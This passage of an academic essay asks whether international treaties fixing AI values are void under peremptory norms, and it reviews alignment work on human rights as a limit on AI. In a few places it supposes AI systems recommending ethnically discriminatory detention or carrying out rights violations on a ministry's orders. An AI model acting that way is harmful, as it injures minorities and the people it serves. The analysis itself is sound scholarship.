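The clause on the occupied territory probably makes the treaty void, because the ICJ has recognized self-determination as a peremptory norm in cases of foreign occupation. The argument that it does is strongest if the parties' values cover things such as what AI systems teach children. If the clause conflicts with self-determination, the whole treaty is void, even if the parties remove the detention clause.

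Drafters could avoid this by not naming the territory, since a court could then read the treaty as excluding it, as happened in the 2016 Western Sahara case. If the territory were an ordinary province of one of the parties, the treaty would probably be valid even if nobody had consulted the people there.

The moral view relies less on the territory's status. Fox-Decent and Criddle hold that a state owes human-rights duties to everyone subject to its power, including noncitizens. *The Internal Morality of International Law* explains that *Fiduciaries of Humanity* derives its ban on domination from a broader "prohibition on unilateralism". On that view, the parties may not choose the people's values for them, however good those values are.

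Constitutionalists and pluralists would both object to the clause but disagree about the remedy. Constitutionalists would want the treaty to be void for every party, whereas a European court could annul only the EU's decision to join. Rawls would object that the clause violates a people's independence, and Third World critics would see it as another version of the old claim to civilize people who had not asked for it.

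### Values as dispositions

Each of these clauses requires AI systems to behave in a certain way, but governments might prefer to agree on more general values, such as respect for public order. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that research on aligning AI with values rarely defines "values". In the method it describes, developers turn people's preferences into a numerical reward and adjust the model until its outputs score well. The result is best understood as a disposition to respond in certain ways across many situations, including some nobody tested.

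The relevant state acts are agreeing to require a disposition, writing it into law and using systems that have it. The disposition alone is not an act of state, so if a company's chatbot insults an ethnic group, the state has not necessarily done anything. Article 53 applies to the agreement, which means a lawyer has to decide whether the required disposition itself conflicts with a peremptory norm.

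It may be impossible to tell from a clause's text whether it conflicts with a peremptory norm. Suppose a treaty requires police systems to give priority to public order, and one system learns from past arrests to recommend detaining members of a minority far more often than other people. If another system could meet the same requirement without discriminating, the treaty is valid and the state must correct or replace the first system. If tests showed that no system could meet the requirement without systematic racial discrimination, the requirement itself would conflict with the norm.

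Timing makes this harder because Article 53 applies at the moment states conclude the treaty, which may be years before anyone builds the systems. A treaty could therefore be void from its first day even though the states had no way of knowing. To prove it, a lawyer would need evidence from many cases, such as a comparison of the systems' recommendations on thousands of files before and after changing only the ethnicity in each. Governments could reduce this risk by making the duty to build in a value depend on such tests.

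### Clauses that permit harm

A conflict is even harder to detect in a clause that only permits harmful uses. A treaty that allowed each party to detain people by ethnicity and barred the others from objecting would plainly be an attempt to release the parties from the peremptory norm. But a clause providing that "nothing in this agreement restricts police use of AI" would probably be valid, because it would limit only the agreement's own reach. The norm would still apply, so a government that used AI for ethnic detention would still break the law.

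A clause requiring AI systems to obey all lawful orders of the state where they operate might do more damage. A court should interpret "lawful" to include international law, so that the clause never required a system to help with genocide. But a ministry would give the order long before a court reviewed it, and developers might already have removed the system's ability to refuse. Human clerks and guards sometimes refuse such orders. No peremptory norm clearly requires machines to be able to refuse them, which is a good reason for an AI-values agreement to require it.

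### Human rights as the limit

Some writers on AI alignment have proposed making human rights the limit on what AI systems may do. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) contains an influential early version of this proposal. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, because building one moral doctrine into powerful systems would impose it on people who don't share it. Human rights are one candidate, since people in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions support them for their own reasons.

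He gives three reasons why each society's own principles are not enough. First, some popular practices are oppressive, and governing a territory does not by itself give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Second, societies with different values come into conflict. Third, AI may be as hard to divide along national borders as the internet. The first reason is a strong objection to the clauses on family law and the occupied territory.

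Gabriel also notes that widely supported negative rights, which protect people from interference, give little guidance about what a system should do. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance but have less support. Human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a machine. He concludes that talk of a global consensus on AI may be premature. His caution is justified, because consensus is weakest on clauses like the one on family law, where an agreed limit would make the most difference.

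Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, turn the idea into a design. An international convention would list the negative rights that every AI system must respect. Before acting, an advanced system would discard any plan that it predicted would violate one of these rights. A behaviour would comply with human rights if a designated court or similar body would judge that it did, so developers could train systems on past decisions. The system would learn to determine which rights are relevant, whether the plan interferes with them, and whether the interference is justified. For example, it would learn to weigh free speech against privacy as a court does when the two conflict.

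The proposal deals well with a system that violates people's rights while pursuing some other goal. It does much less about governments that order the violation. Bajgar and Horenovsky limit it to civilian uses and exclude military and security uses, which would rule out the detention clause and probably message scanning. They expect even authoritarian governments to agree, because no government wants AI violating rights on its own initiative. But a government may fear an uncontrolled system and still want an obedient one to track down the government's critics.

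Much would also depend on who appoints the judges. If the sixty governments chose them, the systems might learn that banning criticism is a justified limit on speech. The paper also describes the penalty for a violation as very high but finite, so that a system can include it in ordinary expected-value calculations. A finite penalty may be the only workable way to handle small risks, but it is a poor model for an absolute ban because a large enough reward could outweigh it.

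*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) builds on Gabriel's argument and answers relativists with Donnelly's distinction between the ways rights are universal and the ways they are relative. It treats human rights as a baseline to which communities can add. This makes sense if local values only add protection, but the family-law clause uses local values to reduce it.

In a 2025 article, *A matter of principle?*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling put more weight on fair procedures and on justifying a system's principles to the people it affects. They can therefore object directly to the clause on the occupied territory, whose people had no part in the procedure. But a fair procedure could still produce a rule that harms a minority, so it cannot replace minimum human-rights standards.

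*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) presents HumRightsBench, which tests whether a language model can spot human rights violations in realistic scenarios and connect them to the relevant law. Its standards come from UN treaties and the general comments of the committees that supervise them, rather than from surveys of what people prefer. This is an advantage, since a majority might favour the detention clause. But the paper overstates the legal status of these sources when it attributes "determinate legal force" to all of them. General comments are not binding, and treaties bind only their parties, subject to reservations, so the correct legal answer about divorce may differ between two countries.

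A model might also recognize a violation and carry it out anyway when a ministry tells it to. The paper presents recognition as a first step and leaves control of the model's behaviour to later work.

*UDHRBench* (2026) measures models against the Universal Declaration and argues that measures such as toxicity scores and refusal rates do not correspond to the human-rights principles in recent AI laws. A model can indeed be polite and still help a landlord discriminate. But the Universal Declaration covers privacy, expression and equality in marriage as well as slavery and torture. A model that followed it should object to both the ban on criticism and ethnic detention, although only ethnic detention would make the treaty void. Such a benchmark is therefore more useful for judging whether an agreement deserves support than for judging whether it is valid.
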